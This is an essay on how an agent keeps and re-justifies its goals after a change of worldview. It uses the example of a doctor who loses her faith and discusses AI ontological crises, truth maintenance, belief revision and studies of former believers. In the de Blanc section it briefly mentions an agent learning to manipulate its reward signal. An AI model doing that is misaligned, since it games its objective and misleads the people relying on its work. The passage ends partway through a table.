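# How an agent can keep its goals and justify them anew after a change of worldview

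## Goals, justifications and the concepts they are stated in

Re-grounding means keeping a goal while replacing its justification. People do it when they leave a religion but go on telling the truth, or drop a political doctrine but go on helping the poor. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, where an engineer may define a machine's goal in terms of one picture of the world and the machine may later learn a better one. In both cases the agent's *worldview* (all its beliefs about what exists and how the world works) changes, and the agent or its builder has to work out which goals still make sense. Philosophers of science have long studied the related question of what happens to old concepts, such as heat or demons, when a better theory replaces the one they came from.

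Consider a doctor at a mission hospital who, after twenty years there, stops believing in God. Until then she had six goals. If a colleague had asked for her reasons, she would have answered roughly like this:

| Goal | Her reasons | Terminal or instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Heal the sick | God commands mercy; she also hates to see people suffer | Terminal |
| Tell patients the truth | God forbids lying; patients who trust her take their medicine | Both |
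| Keep the Sabbath | God commands it, and obedience leads to heaven | Instrumental |
| Give away a tenth of her income | God commands it, and obedience leads to heaven; the money also feeds poor families | Instrumental |
| Convert her patients | Converts reach heaven | Instrumental |
| Reach heaven | Nothing could be better than to be with God | Terminal |

### The goal and the reasons for it

The *justification* of a goal is the set of beliefs and other goals an agent would cite as reasons for having it. The same goal can easily have different justifications. An atheist surgeon in the same hospital may share the doctor's first goal but none of her religious reasons, and the doctor herself has a reason for telling the truth that does not involve God.

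Some designers of software agents keep goals and their justifications in separate records. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) sets out a formal vocabulary for programs that reason about beliefs, desires and intentions. It treats justifications as separate entities, so a person inspecting the program can reconstruct the deliberation behind a given mental state. It also separates goals from desires, so several agents can share a goal without sharing a motive. With records like these, a designer can at least state the doctor's problem exactly, as the question of what should happen to the entry for a goal when the entry for its reason has gone.

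The last column of the table shows whether each goal is terminal or instrumental. An agent has a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it serves some other goal. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still pursue the goal after learning that it didn't serve the other one. The doctor's goal of converting people is instrumental, because she would stop if she learned that conversion made no difference to anyone's salvation. Healing is a terminal goal for her, since she would continue even if she learned that it made no difference to her own salvation.

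Even a terminal goal can have a justification that a change of belief would remove. The doctor values healing for its own sake, and she also believes that God's command makes it right. This belief gives her a reason to heal without turning healing into an instrumental goal, since she doesn't heal as a means of fulfilling the command. When she loses her faith, she loses that reason too.

### The terms of a goal

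An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The doctor's ontology contained patients, fevers, wages and days of the week, as well as God, souls, sin and heaven. She can state the goal of healing the sick using only the everyday items, but she needs the religious ones to state the goal of reaching heaven. She could go on giving away exactly a tenth of her income, since that takes only arithmetic, though she might start to wonder why it should be a tenth. Whether she can still keep the Sabbath depends on how the goal is worded. She can follow it as "Rest every seventh day", but not as "Honour the day that God made holy", because that wording refers to God.

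So her loss of faith removes reasons for some goals that she can still state, and it removes the concepts she used to state others.

An agent is usually said to be in an *ontological crisis* when its goals are stated in an ontology it has given up. The term comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which assumes that an agent's goal takes the form of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. The function is written U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the agent's ontology and ℝ is the real numbers. Because the function is defined only on the states of O₀, an agent that comes to believe another ontology, O₁, is a more accurate model cannot compare its options until it has somehow translated the function to O₁.

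De Blanc's example is an agent whose task is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers know classical physics, so they define temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and which may not refer to atoms at all. The region can still be warm or cold, but the agent can no longer tell which. De Blanc proposed a mathematical method for mapping states of the new model onto states of the old one.

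De Blanc considered a simple way to avoid the whole difficulty, which is to give the agent goals that concern only its own sensory inputs. No discovery can unsettle such goals, because the list of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes lies behind them. He found this unsatisfactory because people build machines to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, one that the agent may learn to manipulate. The doctor would reject it for much the same reason. She wants her patients to recover, and a drug that made her believe they had recovered would be no use to her. A change in an agent's picture of the outside world can unsettle its goals about that world, and this risk seems to come with having such goals.

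### A robot that could no longer find coins

In December 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a simpler case. A household robot's job is to find and collect spare change. In its world model, everyday objects are basic items with shapes and colours that obey something like high-school physics, and the people and pets in the house obey some rudimentary psychology. The robot's utility function takes a list of such objects as its input. The robot works well until a prankster "upgrades" its world model to modern particle physics. The utility function then receives particles instead of objects and returns an error, and the program that controls the robot crashes.

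The coins are still under the sofa, and the robot's camera and arm work as before. Its new model describes the room more accurately than the old one. The robot lacks only a rule for deciding which collections of particles are coins.

Wei Dai thought people were in a similar position without noticing it. In everyday thinking, a person's pain is like a label attached to that person, and human preferences operate on the label. A list of particles with their positions and velocities contains no such label. On his account, people escape the robot's fate because they never fully replace their everyday picture of themselves, other people and inert matter with the physical one. They leave their preferences attached to the everyday picture and use physics only where it helps with a prediction. Wei Dai doubted that this arrangement could last into a future in which minds can be copied or merged, since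 the everyday picture has no settled way of counting such minds.

### Concepts that depend on what people care about

A patient engineer could write the missing rule for what counts as a coin by specifying the amount and composition of the metal and the size of the disc. Other concepts are harder to define this way. A *value-laden concept* is one whose boundary nobody can draw without knowing what people care about. The entry *Value-laden* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains the idea using the example of a cure for cancer.

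Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cure that has no important side effects. One candidate raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent and noticeably alters the patient's emotional state. Most people would worry only about the second change. A system with an excellent knowledge of biology could predict both changes precisely and still be unable to tell which is important, because that depends on what patients value about their lives, not on the chemistry. Similarly, biology can establish what vodka does to a liver, but people who agree on those facts can still disagree on whether vodka is poisonous.

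Value-laden concepts are especially likely to fail when an agent applies them to new kinds of cases. Arbital describes programmers who teach a system the concept "person" by example: Alice, Bob and Carol are people, rocks and shoes are not. The system then encounters a human brain in frozen storage. By most simple physical measures, the brain resembles a rock more than Alice, so a system that extends the category in the simplest way will probably classify it with the rocks. The programmers would want the system to be careful with the brain, for reasons the examples didn't cover.

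Even the doctor's least religious goal, healing the sick, is stated in a value-laden term. A physiologist can measure how far a body departs from the average, but which departures count as illness depends partly on what people want to be able to do. The doctor already knows what people want to be able to do, and she will still know it after she loses her faith. A machine programmed to heal the sick would have to acquire that knowledge, and would need it again each time it revised its theory of biology.

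### Parts, absences and mixtures

An agent can be forced out of its old ontology by several kinds of discovery, and they do very different things to its goals.

Discovering that a thing consists of parts is no reason to stop valuing it. Heat is the standard example. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake, and whose scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair because they conclude that there is "really" no heat, only moving particles. But physicists have only found out what heat is. The bathwater is as warm as before, and anyone who cared about warm baths can still care about them. Medicine has made many similar discoveries, and learning that microbes cause an infection gives doctors no reason to stop treating it.

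The despair is still real, and *ontology identification*, a LessWrong entry on how a machine could locate the objects of its goals in a changing world model, suggests a cause. Human feelings evolved together with mental images of faces, colours and other people, and they respond to those images but not to an imagined cloud of atoms. A person may then conclude that nothing made of atoms could matter, when the new description has only failed to trigger the old feeling.

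Sometimes the thing a goal refers to turns out not to exist. Earlier physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* puts demons in this class and contrasts them with light. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they changed their conception of it a great deal but did not conclude that there was no light. But nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome could sensibly be identified with a malevolent spirit. A healer whose goal was to drive a demon out of a boy has therefore lost that goal for good. The boy still has fits, however, and if those were what troubled the healer, the healer can still try to stop them.

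The doctor now believes that God, like caloric and demons, does not exist, so she cannot identify God with something more basic, as physicists identified heat with the motion of particles. Someone who had defined goodness as whatever God wants could still go on in a few ways, such as looking for a substitute for God or returning to the concerns that came before that theory of goodness.

Sometimes a single concept turns out to have covered several things. Arbital's imaginary species might have valued "warmth" in both chili peppers and fireplaces, then learned from physics that the two have little in common. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy, and social constructions. In these cases the things are all real, but the agent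 has to decide which of them it cared about. The doctor may find that "saving a patient's soul" had meant peace of mind, a better way of living and eternal life, and that the first two are still possible.

These discoveries overlap. Take a machine with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others. Its designers knew of atoms and nothing smaller. The machine then learns nuclear physics and discovers that atoms have parts, so it can redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. It can also now see that carbon-14 atoms have two more neutrons than the common kind. They form the same bonds but weigh more, which raises the question of whether they should count. *Ontology identification* compares this with the standing of chimpanzees. Once people know that minds have parts, they can ask about a creature that has some parts of a human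 mind but lacks others, such as recursive language, and brain anatomy will not settle how much to care about it. An agent that redefines a concept in terms of smaller pieces may therefore also decide a question of value, possibly without noticing.

Philosophers dispute the distinction between finding the parts of a thing and finding that it does not exist. W. V. O. Quine asked in 1960 whether a physical theory of the mind gets rid of pain and anger or merely explains what they are, and he concluded that there was no real difference. William Ramsey, who wrote the Stanford entry, thinks this conflates two distinct things. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, defends Quine and his successor Richard Rorty, arguing that they saw the distinction but denied that it mattered much. In Rorty's view, people who say that light "turned out to be" radiation while demons "turned out not to exist"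 are reporting their own reactions to the two changes more than any deep difference between them.

If Rorty is right, the doctor has some freedom in how she describes her change of worldview. She could say that there is no God, or that God was only ever the love between people. But in either case she no longer expects to meet her dead patients again, so she has the same problem with a goal that depended on meeting them.

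### How severe a crisis is loss of faith?

*Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives a believer's loss of faith as "a clear example" of an ontological crisis in a human. According to the entry, the believer's motivations come from a specific view of life. When the believer loses that view, the motivations become obsolete or even nonsensical and have to be reconstructed.

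Wei Dai was looking for cases in which people had come through an ontological crisis successfully, and he thought that losing belief in gods was at most a mild crisis. The believer's ontology consists of gods, the self, other people and inert matter. The unbeliever keeps everything except the gods, which is a much smaller change than moving to an ontology of particles.

Suppose the doctor rates states of the world by U = h + 100s, where h is the health of her patients and s is the number of souls saved. When she stops believing in souls, she sets s = 0 everywhere and ranks states by h alone. The formula still works because zero was always a permissible value of s. A physicist's list of particles, however, would give her neither h nor s, so she could not calculate U. The robot had the same problem.

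The argument works only if the formula contains h. One participant pointed out that a person might derive every moral conclusion from the single principle that one ought to do what God wants. In the toy version, this person has U = s, so when s is zero all states are equally good. Wei Dai questioned whether anyone is like that. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, which suggests that God's approval is only one of many things they care about, whatever theory they profess, and that they still care about the others when they give up the theory. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because a believer may sincerely put God above everything and still sin out of weakness, just as a smoker may sincerely want to stop and still smoke.

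Another participant raised a different objection. A thing that is real but not fundamental can in principle be identified with something in the new ontology, however hard that may be to find, but a thing that isn't real has no counterpart there. By that standard, losing belief in God is a harder case than discovering atoms, even though it means giving up far less of the old picture.

Wei Dai seems right about most of the doctor's goals but wrong about at least one. She can still state what it is to heal a patient, tell the truth and give away a tenth of her income, so the wiki's claim that a believer's goals turn into nonsense is far too sweeping for her. The claim is about right for her goal of reaching heaven. Setting the number of gods to zero does not help with that goal, because she learns only that she cannot reach heaven, not whether her hope included something else she could still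 pursue. The size of the change in ontology is also a poor guide to how much she has lost. Only a few items have disappeared from her list of what exists, but God or heaven was among her reasons for all six goals.

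## How goals depend on beliefs, and which lose their support

The doctor's goals depended on her faith in at least four ways. She believed that converting people was a way to save them, that heaven existed and could be reached, that God had the authority to command her, and that scripture was a reliable guide to what is good. When she loses her faith, what happens to each goal depends largely on which of these beliefs supported it.

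### Means, object, authority and testimony

The doctor's goal of converting her patients depended on her belief that conversion would save their souls. If she had lost only that belief and kept the rest of her faith, she would have looked for another way to save them. An agent that loses only a belief about how to achieve an end still has the end. But the doctor no longer thinks there are souls to save, so she has lost the end as well.

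The goal of reaching heaven depends on heaven existing. When the doctor concludes that there is no heaven, there is nothing she can do to reach it, but she hasn't discovered that she was wrong to want it. She may go on wishing for it, much as people wish that the dead would come back.

She kept the Sabbath because she believed an authority had commanded it. She can still rest every seventh day, and she may enjoy it, but nobody has ordered her to. She is like a sentry whose government has dissolved. There may still be good reasons for him to guard the bridge, but his orders are no longer one of them.

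Testimony is easy to confuse with authority because the same book can contain both. A verse against lending money at high interest, for example, could be read either way. If the doctor read it as an order, it loses its force once she stops believing in the one who gave it. If she read it as a report that high interest ruins the poor, she has lost her source for that claim, but she can still check whether it is true. She may not know which way she had been reading the verse, since a believer rarely has to choose.

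### The beliefs a goal needs and the beliefs that stop it

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, give a longer list. They postulate that a cognitive agent cannot activate, maintain or pursue any goal without beliefs that support it, though the agent may hold those beliefs only implicitly. They follow a goal through four stages, from a desire to something the agent is ready to act on. At each stage, the goal may need some beliefs to be present and others to be absent.

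| Stage | Beliefs the goal needs | Beliefs that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something has happened that calls up the goal, such as a patient crying out | None |
| Evaluation | None | The goal is impossible, already achieved, or will come about by itself |
| Deliberation | The goal is valuable, or will soon be out of reach | It costs too much, or conflicts with a goal the agent prefers |
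| Checking | Some action would achieve it | The agent lacks the skill or the opportunity |

The difference between the two columns of beliefs separates an agnostic, who has stopped believing that there is a God, from an atheist, who believes that there is none. Both have lost beliefs that some of their goals needed, but only the atheist has gained beliefs that stop a goal. If the doctor becomes an agnostic, she no longer believes that keeping the Sabbath leads to heaven, so she can't keep it for that purpose. On this account she can still have heaven as a goal, because she doesn't believe it is impossible, though she no longer knows of any way to get there. If she becomes an atheist, heaven fails at the evaluation stage and drops back to being a desire.

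The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an older rule that leaves out most of the table. As *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) summarises it, an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved the intention or cannot achieve it. Under that rule alone, the doctor would keep the Sabbath for the rest of her life, because she can always rest on the seventh day. The rule makes no provision for her discovery that there is no longer any point in doing so.

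Healing the sick fits the postulate less well, because the doctor's hatred of seeing people suffer is a feeling. It moves her to act only when she believes a patient is in pain, but she will keep forming such beliefs whatever she thinks about God. Paglieri and Castelfranchi list the activation of goals by emotion among the open questions about their model. They also ask whether an agent needs beliefs about value or could use preferences instead. If feelings can support a goal directly, a change of worldview should leave some goals almost untouched, because they never depended on the worldview.

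### Truth maintenance, step by step

Working out what happens to all six goals together requires a record of the reasons and a procedure for going through it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle designed such a system for reasoning programs. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) deals mainly with beliefs but also outlines how a program could use rules to choose what to want and what to do. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) restates the system in a simpler form, in which the stored items, called nodes, can represent desires as well as beliefs.

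Every node has one of two labels, *in* (the program currently holds it) or *out* (it doesn't). The program stores each reason as a triple (I, O, c). If all the nodes in list I are *in* and all the nodes in list O are *out*, the conclusion c must be *in*. A premise is a reason with two empty lists, ({}, {}, c), so its conclusion holds unconditionally. A node may have several reasons.

A set of labels is acceptable when it meets two conditions. First, whenever a reason's lists are satisfied, its conclusion must be labelled "in". Second, every node labelled "in" must have a chain of valid reasons leading to it, in which each step uses only nodes that earlier steps have established. The second condition rules out circular arguments.

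A lecture slide called *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* breaks down the updating for the case where somebody adds a reason. Withdrawing a premise works in much the same way:

1. The user deletes the premise.
2. The program lists every node that depended on it, directly or through other nodes, and suspends their labels.
3. For each node on the list, the program looks for a valid reason that doesn't lead back to the node itself. If it finds one, it labels the node in, and otherwise out.
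4. It passes each change on to the nodes that depend on the changed one, until every node has a label again.

Here is the doctor's file. The numbers in the third column refer to other items, and a semicolon separates independent reasons. All fourteen items are initially labeled "in", and the last column shows their labels after she withdraws the premise that God exists.

| No. | Item | Reasons | Label afterwards |
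|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | God exists | Premise (now withdrawn); 2 | Out |
| 2 | Scripture is true | 1 | Out |
| 3 | God commands mercy, honesty, the Sabbath and the tithe | 1 and 2 | Out |
| 4 | Obedience and conversion lead to heaven | 2 | Out |
| 5 | Nothing could be better than to be with God | Premise | In |
| 6 | She hates to see people suffer | Premise | In |
| 7 | Patients who trust her take their medicine | Premise | In |
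| 8 | Her money feeds poor families | Premise | In |
| 9 | **Heal the sick** | 3; 6 | In |
| 10 | **Tell patients the truth** | 3; 7 and 9 | In |
| 11 | **Reach heaven** | 4 and 5 | Out |
| 12 | **Keep the Sabbath** | 3, 4 and 11 | Out |
| 13 | **Give away a tenth of her income** | 3, 4 and 11; 6 and 8 | In |
| 14 | **Convert her patients** | 4 and 5 | Out |

When she deletes the premise, the program suspends items 1 to 4 and all six goals. "God exists" still has one recorded reason, that scripture is true, but the only recorded reason for that is that God exists and inspired it. A program that checked only whether each item had a reason would keep both forever. Doyle's program looks for a chain of reasons that starts outside this circle, doesn't find one, and labels both items "out". It also labels God's commands and the route to heaven "out", because they depend on those two items.

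The doctor regains the goal of healing because she hates to see people suffer. She regains truth-telling next, since its second reason depends on both the goal of healing and the fact about trust. She regains giving because the money relieves suffering. She has no other reasons for reaching heaven, keeping the Sabbath or converting patients, so she does not regain those goals. She may still think that nothing could be better than to be with God, if there were one, but item 5 can't support a goal by itself.

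The labels don't show all the support the doctor's goals have lost. Her remaining reason for telling the truth is that trusting patients take their medicine. Unlike God's ban on lying, this reason doesn't apply when a dying man with no medicine left to take asks her whether he will recover. Likewise, items 6 and 8 are reasons to give money away but not to give exactly a tenth. If she had filed the giving and the amount as separate goals, the procedure would have removed the amount, but it can't separate things the file records as one goal.

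The result also depends on how she states her reasons. Suppose her reason for wanting to reach heaven is ({5}, {"there is no heaven"}, 11). The goal then stays in when she withdraws the premise that God exists, and goes out only when she adds "there is no heaven" to her beliefs. This is the earlier difference between the agnostic and the atheist, in Doyle's notation. The Sabbath and the conversions go out either way, because both need item 4.

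Doyle's program never withdraws a premise on its own. When an item the user has marked as a contradiction becomes believed, a separate routine searches the argument behind it for an assumption, meaning an item that is believed only because some other item is not. If the routine finds an assumption, it withdraws it. If the argument contains only premises and ordinary reasons, the contradiction stays. So a doctor who reasoned like the program and held God's existence as a premise could watch a child die, find this impossible to reconcile with a good God, and still believe both that the child died and that God exists. The contradiction could lead her to give up her faith only if she held it as an assumption, such as "God exists, unless there is decisive evidence against it".

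### Changing preferences without changing the weights

A doctor with three goals left still has to choose between them when they conflict, and a list of labels is no help with that. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, offer a model that is. Standard decision theory takes an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed. New information can change the agent's view of which action will lead to which outcome, but not its view of how good the outcomes are. Dietrich and List derive these preferences from the agent's reasons, and so allow them to change:

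x ≿_M y if and only if {R ∈ M : R is true of x} ≥ {R ∈ M : R is true of y}

Here x and y are two options, and M is the set of reasons that currently motivate the agent. Each reason R is a statement that may be true of an option, such as "patients get treated". The left-hand side means that the agent likes x at least as much as y. The sign ≥ on the right is the *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of reasons. The weighing relation is the same for every M, but a change in M can still reverse a preference.

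In the simplest version each reason has a numerical weight and the agent adds them up. Say the doctor can either open her clinic on the seventh day or rest, and that three reasons motivate her:

| Reason | Open the clinic | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Patients get treated (weight 3) | 3 | 0 |
| God commands it (weight 4) | 0 | 4 |
| She recovers her strength (weight 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total while she believes | 3 | 5 |
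| Total after she stops believing | 3 | 1 |

She used to rest and now opens the clinic, although she cares about her patients no more than before. If recovering her strength had a weight of 4, she would still rest after losing her faith. An observer would see no change in her behavior, although the command would no longer be one of her reasons for resting.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences fit their formula if they obey two axioms (given a technical condition on which sets of reasons can motivate the agent). The first is that the agent is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. The second is that a preference between two options doesn't change when the agent acquires new reasons that are true of neither. It also implies that the preference doesn't change when the agent loses such reasons. So if no religious reason applied to either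 of two antibiotics, the doctor's choice between them should stay the same after she loses her faith.

Losing a reason that applies equally to two options can still change which one an agent chooses, because reasons can interact. Suppose a doctor believed that God had a purpose for every illness and every treatment. That belief applied equally to a painful cure and a gentle one, but it may have made the pain seem less important. Without it, she might choose the gentle cure.

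The doctor could have stopped counting the command to rest for either of two reasons. She may no longer believe that "God commands it" is true of any option, or the statement may no longer motivate her. The totals are the same either way, but one could tell the cases apart by asking her whether she would rest if God turned out to exist and to have commanded it. If she says yes, only her information has changed, and standard decision theory can handle that. If she says she wouldn't take such an order even from God, M has changed.

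Dietrich and List think changes of the second sort do happen. They give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and comes to prefer a life of charity, and they argue that he has done more than learn new facts. Losing a religion could involve either sort of change. Someone who leaves because the evidence seems weak is perhaps more likely to say yes to the question than someone who leaves because the commands seem cruel.

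Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Where do preferences come from* that the model makes predictions once it is combined with a hypothesis about which reasons motivate the agent in which circumstances, and how the agent weighs them. This answers the worry that a model with so many adjustable parts could explain any behaviour. For the doctor, the natural hypothesis is that losing her faith removes her religious reasons and doesn't change how she weighs the others. If she also started to care much less about her patients than about her own rest, the hypothesis would be wrong.

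### When nobody remembers the reasons

So far the doctor has known why she has each of her goals. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people generally don't keep such a record even for their beliefs. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman thought that people can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds. If they had to drop every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs.

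Experiments give some support to the psychological half of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, people tend to keep a belief even after learning that its original source was unreliable. The usual explanation is that they have forgotten that the belief came from that source.

Harman attacked what epistemologists call the *foundations* view and defended the *coherence* view. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes how an agent should revise its beliefs under each view. On the foundations view, the agent should give up every belief that no longer has a satisfactory justification and add any that have become justified. On the coherence view, the agent should make its beliefs consistent again while changing as few of them as it can, and where a belief came from is irrelevant. Doyle's program is the standard example of the foundations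 view.

The foundations and coherence theories were both about belief, but they apply to goals fairly easily, and they agree about five of the doctor's six goals. Healing, truth-telling and giving survive on either view. Reaching heaven does not, at least if she is now an atheist, because she thinks it is impossible. Converting patients does not survive either. On the foundations view, she has lost her only reason for it, and on the coherence view, it conflicts with her goal of honesty because she would be teaching patients something she thinks is false.

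The exception is the Sabbath. She has lost her reasons for resting every seventh day, so on the foundations view she should stop. But resting contradicts nothing she now believes or wants, so an agent that makes the fewest possible changes would continue.

Harman's version of the coherence view adds a condition that narrows the gap. It lets people keep a belief whose justification they have forgotten, but not one whose justification they positively believe to be bad. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) uses this condition to challenge Harman's own reading of the experiments. It argues that even on the coherence view, people who have learned that their evidence was worthless should give up the belief. By the same reasoning, Harman's view also implies that the doctor should stop keeping the Sabbath if she remembers that she kept it because God commanded it.

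The two views disagree only when the reasons have been forgotten. Suppose a colleague grew up in a devout home, has never worked on the seventh day, and can't remember anyone telling her why. When she loses her faith, she can't trace the practice to a reason she now rejects. On the foundations view she should still give up the practice, but on Harman's view she may keep it.

The philosopher David Christensen doubted that the mere absence of objections could ever justify keeping a belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares two beliefs for which he can cite no evidence: that India has more people than the United States, and that a coin he tossed out of sight landed tails. Keeping the belief about India is reasonable, which he attributes to other things he knows, such as that he got it from a reliable source and that nobody in his family has ever corrected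 him. He knows nothing comparable about the coin. Hamid Vahid objects that neither is a case of forgotten evidence, because Christensen never had any evidence about the coin and has forgotten only the name of his source on India. Vahid's objection seems right, but it makes such background knowledge look more important, because a person who has it hasn't lost her justification.

Feldman takes a position between the two views. He thinks people often acquire a new justification for a belief after losing the original one. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but his belief was still justified because he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. He would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had neither a forecast nor any reason to trust his hunch.

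This is re-grounding applied to beliefs, and it seems to be the best account of the colleague's position too. If she has noticed over the years that she makes fewer mistakes after a day off, she has a reason to keep resting, though it can't be her parents' reason. If she hasn't noticed this, the habit is harmless, like the hunch about Sunday, but it doesn't justify turning patients away.

### What it costs to keep a record

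Gärdenfors added an economic argument to Harman's psychological one. He thought that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, since an agent rarely has to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analysed how much effort it takes. When all the reasons are of the simple kind in the doctor's table, with nothing on the "out" list, the time an update takes grows at worst with the cube of the number of items the reasons mention. With "unless" clauses it can grow exponentially, but so can the time Gärdenfors's own method takes. Doyle also pointed out that a theory of how people think need not bind someone designing a program, since a machine can store reasons that a person would forget.

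Gärdenfors's method replaces the record of reasons with a ranking of beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. He hoped to recover the reasons from this ranking. Under the definition he discussed, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. This works for a man who wears a hat only because it is raining. Doyle noticed that it fails when a belief has two independent reasons, as with the doctor's healing. She would keep healing if she stopped believing in God's command, and as a believer she would have kept healing even if she had stopped minding the sight of suffering. By this definition, neither is a reason for her to heal.

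del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. That makes the choice between them look more like a choice about what an agent should store than about which changes of mind are possible. But it may still be a mistake to put everything the agent believes on one level. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) contains a proof that four ideas commonly associated with the coherence view are incompatible with a standard way of modelling it, in which an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The paper blames this on ignoring the distinction between beliefs that an agent has derived from others and beliefs that it has not.

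Instrumental and terminal goals differ in a similar way, and Doyle's notation can express the difference. To imitate Harman's conservatism, Doyle suggested giving each belief c an extra reason of the form ({}, {"c has been directly challenged"}, c), which keeps the belief in until it is directly challenged. If the doctor gave all her goals such a reason, she would go on observing the Sabbath and converting patients out of inertia until somebody objected. She could instead give it only to goals that she has for their own sake and can still pursue. She would then keep the goal of healing even if she forgot every reason she ever had for it, but she would give up the Sabbath unless she found a new reason to observe it.

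## What people keep after leaving a religion

Doyle's rules determine what a program does with a goal that has lost its reasons. Psychologists and sociologists have collected a good deal of data on what people do. Most of their studies compare current believers, former believers, and people who were never religious. When former believers still resemble current believers more than the never religious do, researchers call this *religious residue*.

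### Current, former and never believers

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with nationally representative samples. In the first, 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their religion, how helpful they were, and whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well or mainly wanted to do well themselves. About 21 per cent were formerly religious (Young, 2020, *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*). In all three countries, current believers scored highest on these measures, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

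The second study, with 1,626 people from the same countries, added a test of behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer between 5 and 15 minutes for another survey. Current believers donated the most money, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. The result for time was different. Among participants who offered any, current believers offered more than both other groups.

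Young objects that the participants had just answered questions about their religious identity, which could have reminded current and former believers of religious ideas about generosity before they were asked for money. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely because the participants had also answered many other questions. Other research gives Young's objection some support. Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, cites a review that found that religious people give more to charity in general, but also that controlled experiments with private gifts to secular organisations mostly find no such difference.

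The third study used yearly surveys of registered voters in New Zealand from 2009 to 2017, with 31,604 participants. Religious people were about twice as likely to volunteer as non-religious people. In any given year, volunteers who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

That comparison doesn't settle much by itself. Suppose 80 of every 100 volunteers who leave their religion are still volunteering a year later. If the same is true of volunteers who never had a religion, the leavers have kept a habit that volunteers generally keep. Young makes a similar point that being a volunteer may be part of a person's identity whether or not they are religious. The leavers have kept their goal either way, but only a difference between the two groups would show that religion affected whether they kept it.

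### Ten years with young Americans

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a survey of the same young people, taken four times over ten to eleven years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. It covers ten values from a widely used list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Five concern other people and society: tradition, conformity, security, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The other five, such as hedonism and achievement, concern the self.

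Support for tradition, conformity and security followed what the researchers call a stairstep pattern. In an article for The Conversation, members of the team report that the consistently religious were significantly more likely to support these values than the leavers, who were significantly more likely to support them than the consistently non-religious. Benevolence showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the leavers and the non-religious was not statistically significant. The consistently religious were not more likely than the other groups to support universalism.

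So the clearest residue was in values like keeping customs and obeying rules. The values closest to the doctor's goal of healing showed little or no residue, apparently because people without a religion hold them almost as strongly.

People who leave a religion don't always hold values that fall between those of religious and never-religious people. *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021) reports that leavers were more likely than the never religious to value self-direction, hedonism and achievement. The researchers speculate that leavers enjoy freedoms their religion had restricted, but say this needs testing.

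A companion project, *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), applied the same comparison to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, five "moral foundations" that people may treat as morally relevant. Two studies with 312 and 957 participants found the stairstep, and a third found residue among 2,071 young people in a four-wave survey. Fairness was an exception, with similar rates of support among leavers and the consistently religious.

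The residue in values was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent among people who had left Catholicism, mainline Protestantism or other traditions. Schwadel suggests this is because evangelicals take part more in their churches and hear more of the message. The companion project also found signs that the residue fades with time, since the longer ago people had left, the more their morals resembled those of people who had never been religious.

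### How much remains

A stairstep gives the order of the groups but not the height of the steps. If B, F and N are the average scores of believers, former believers and lifelong nonbelievers, one can measure the residue as

share remaining = (F − N) / (B − N)

A share of 1 means that former believers score like believers, and a share of 0 that they score like people who never believed.

*Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) reports average scores for values and spirituality from a survey of 404 adults in Belgium, mostly women, recruited through chains of acquaintances. Of these, 126 were raised religious and still believed in God, 123 were raised religious but no longer believed, and 123 were neither raised religious nor believed. Values are scored on a six-point scale and spirituality on a seven-point scale.

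| Measure | Believers | Former believers | Lifelong nonbelievers | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
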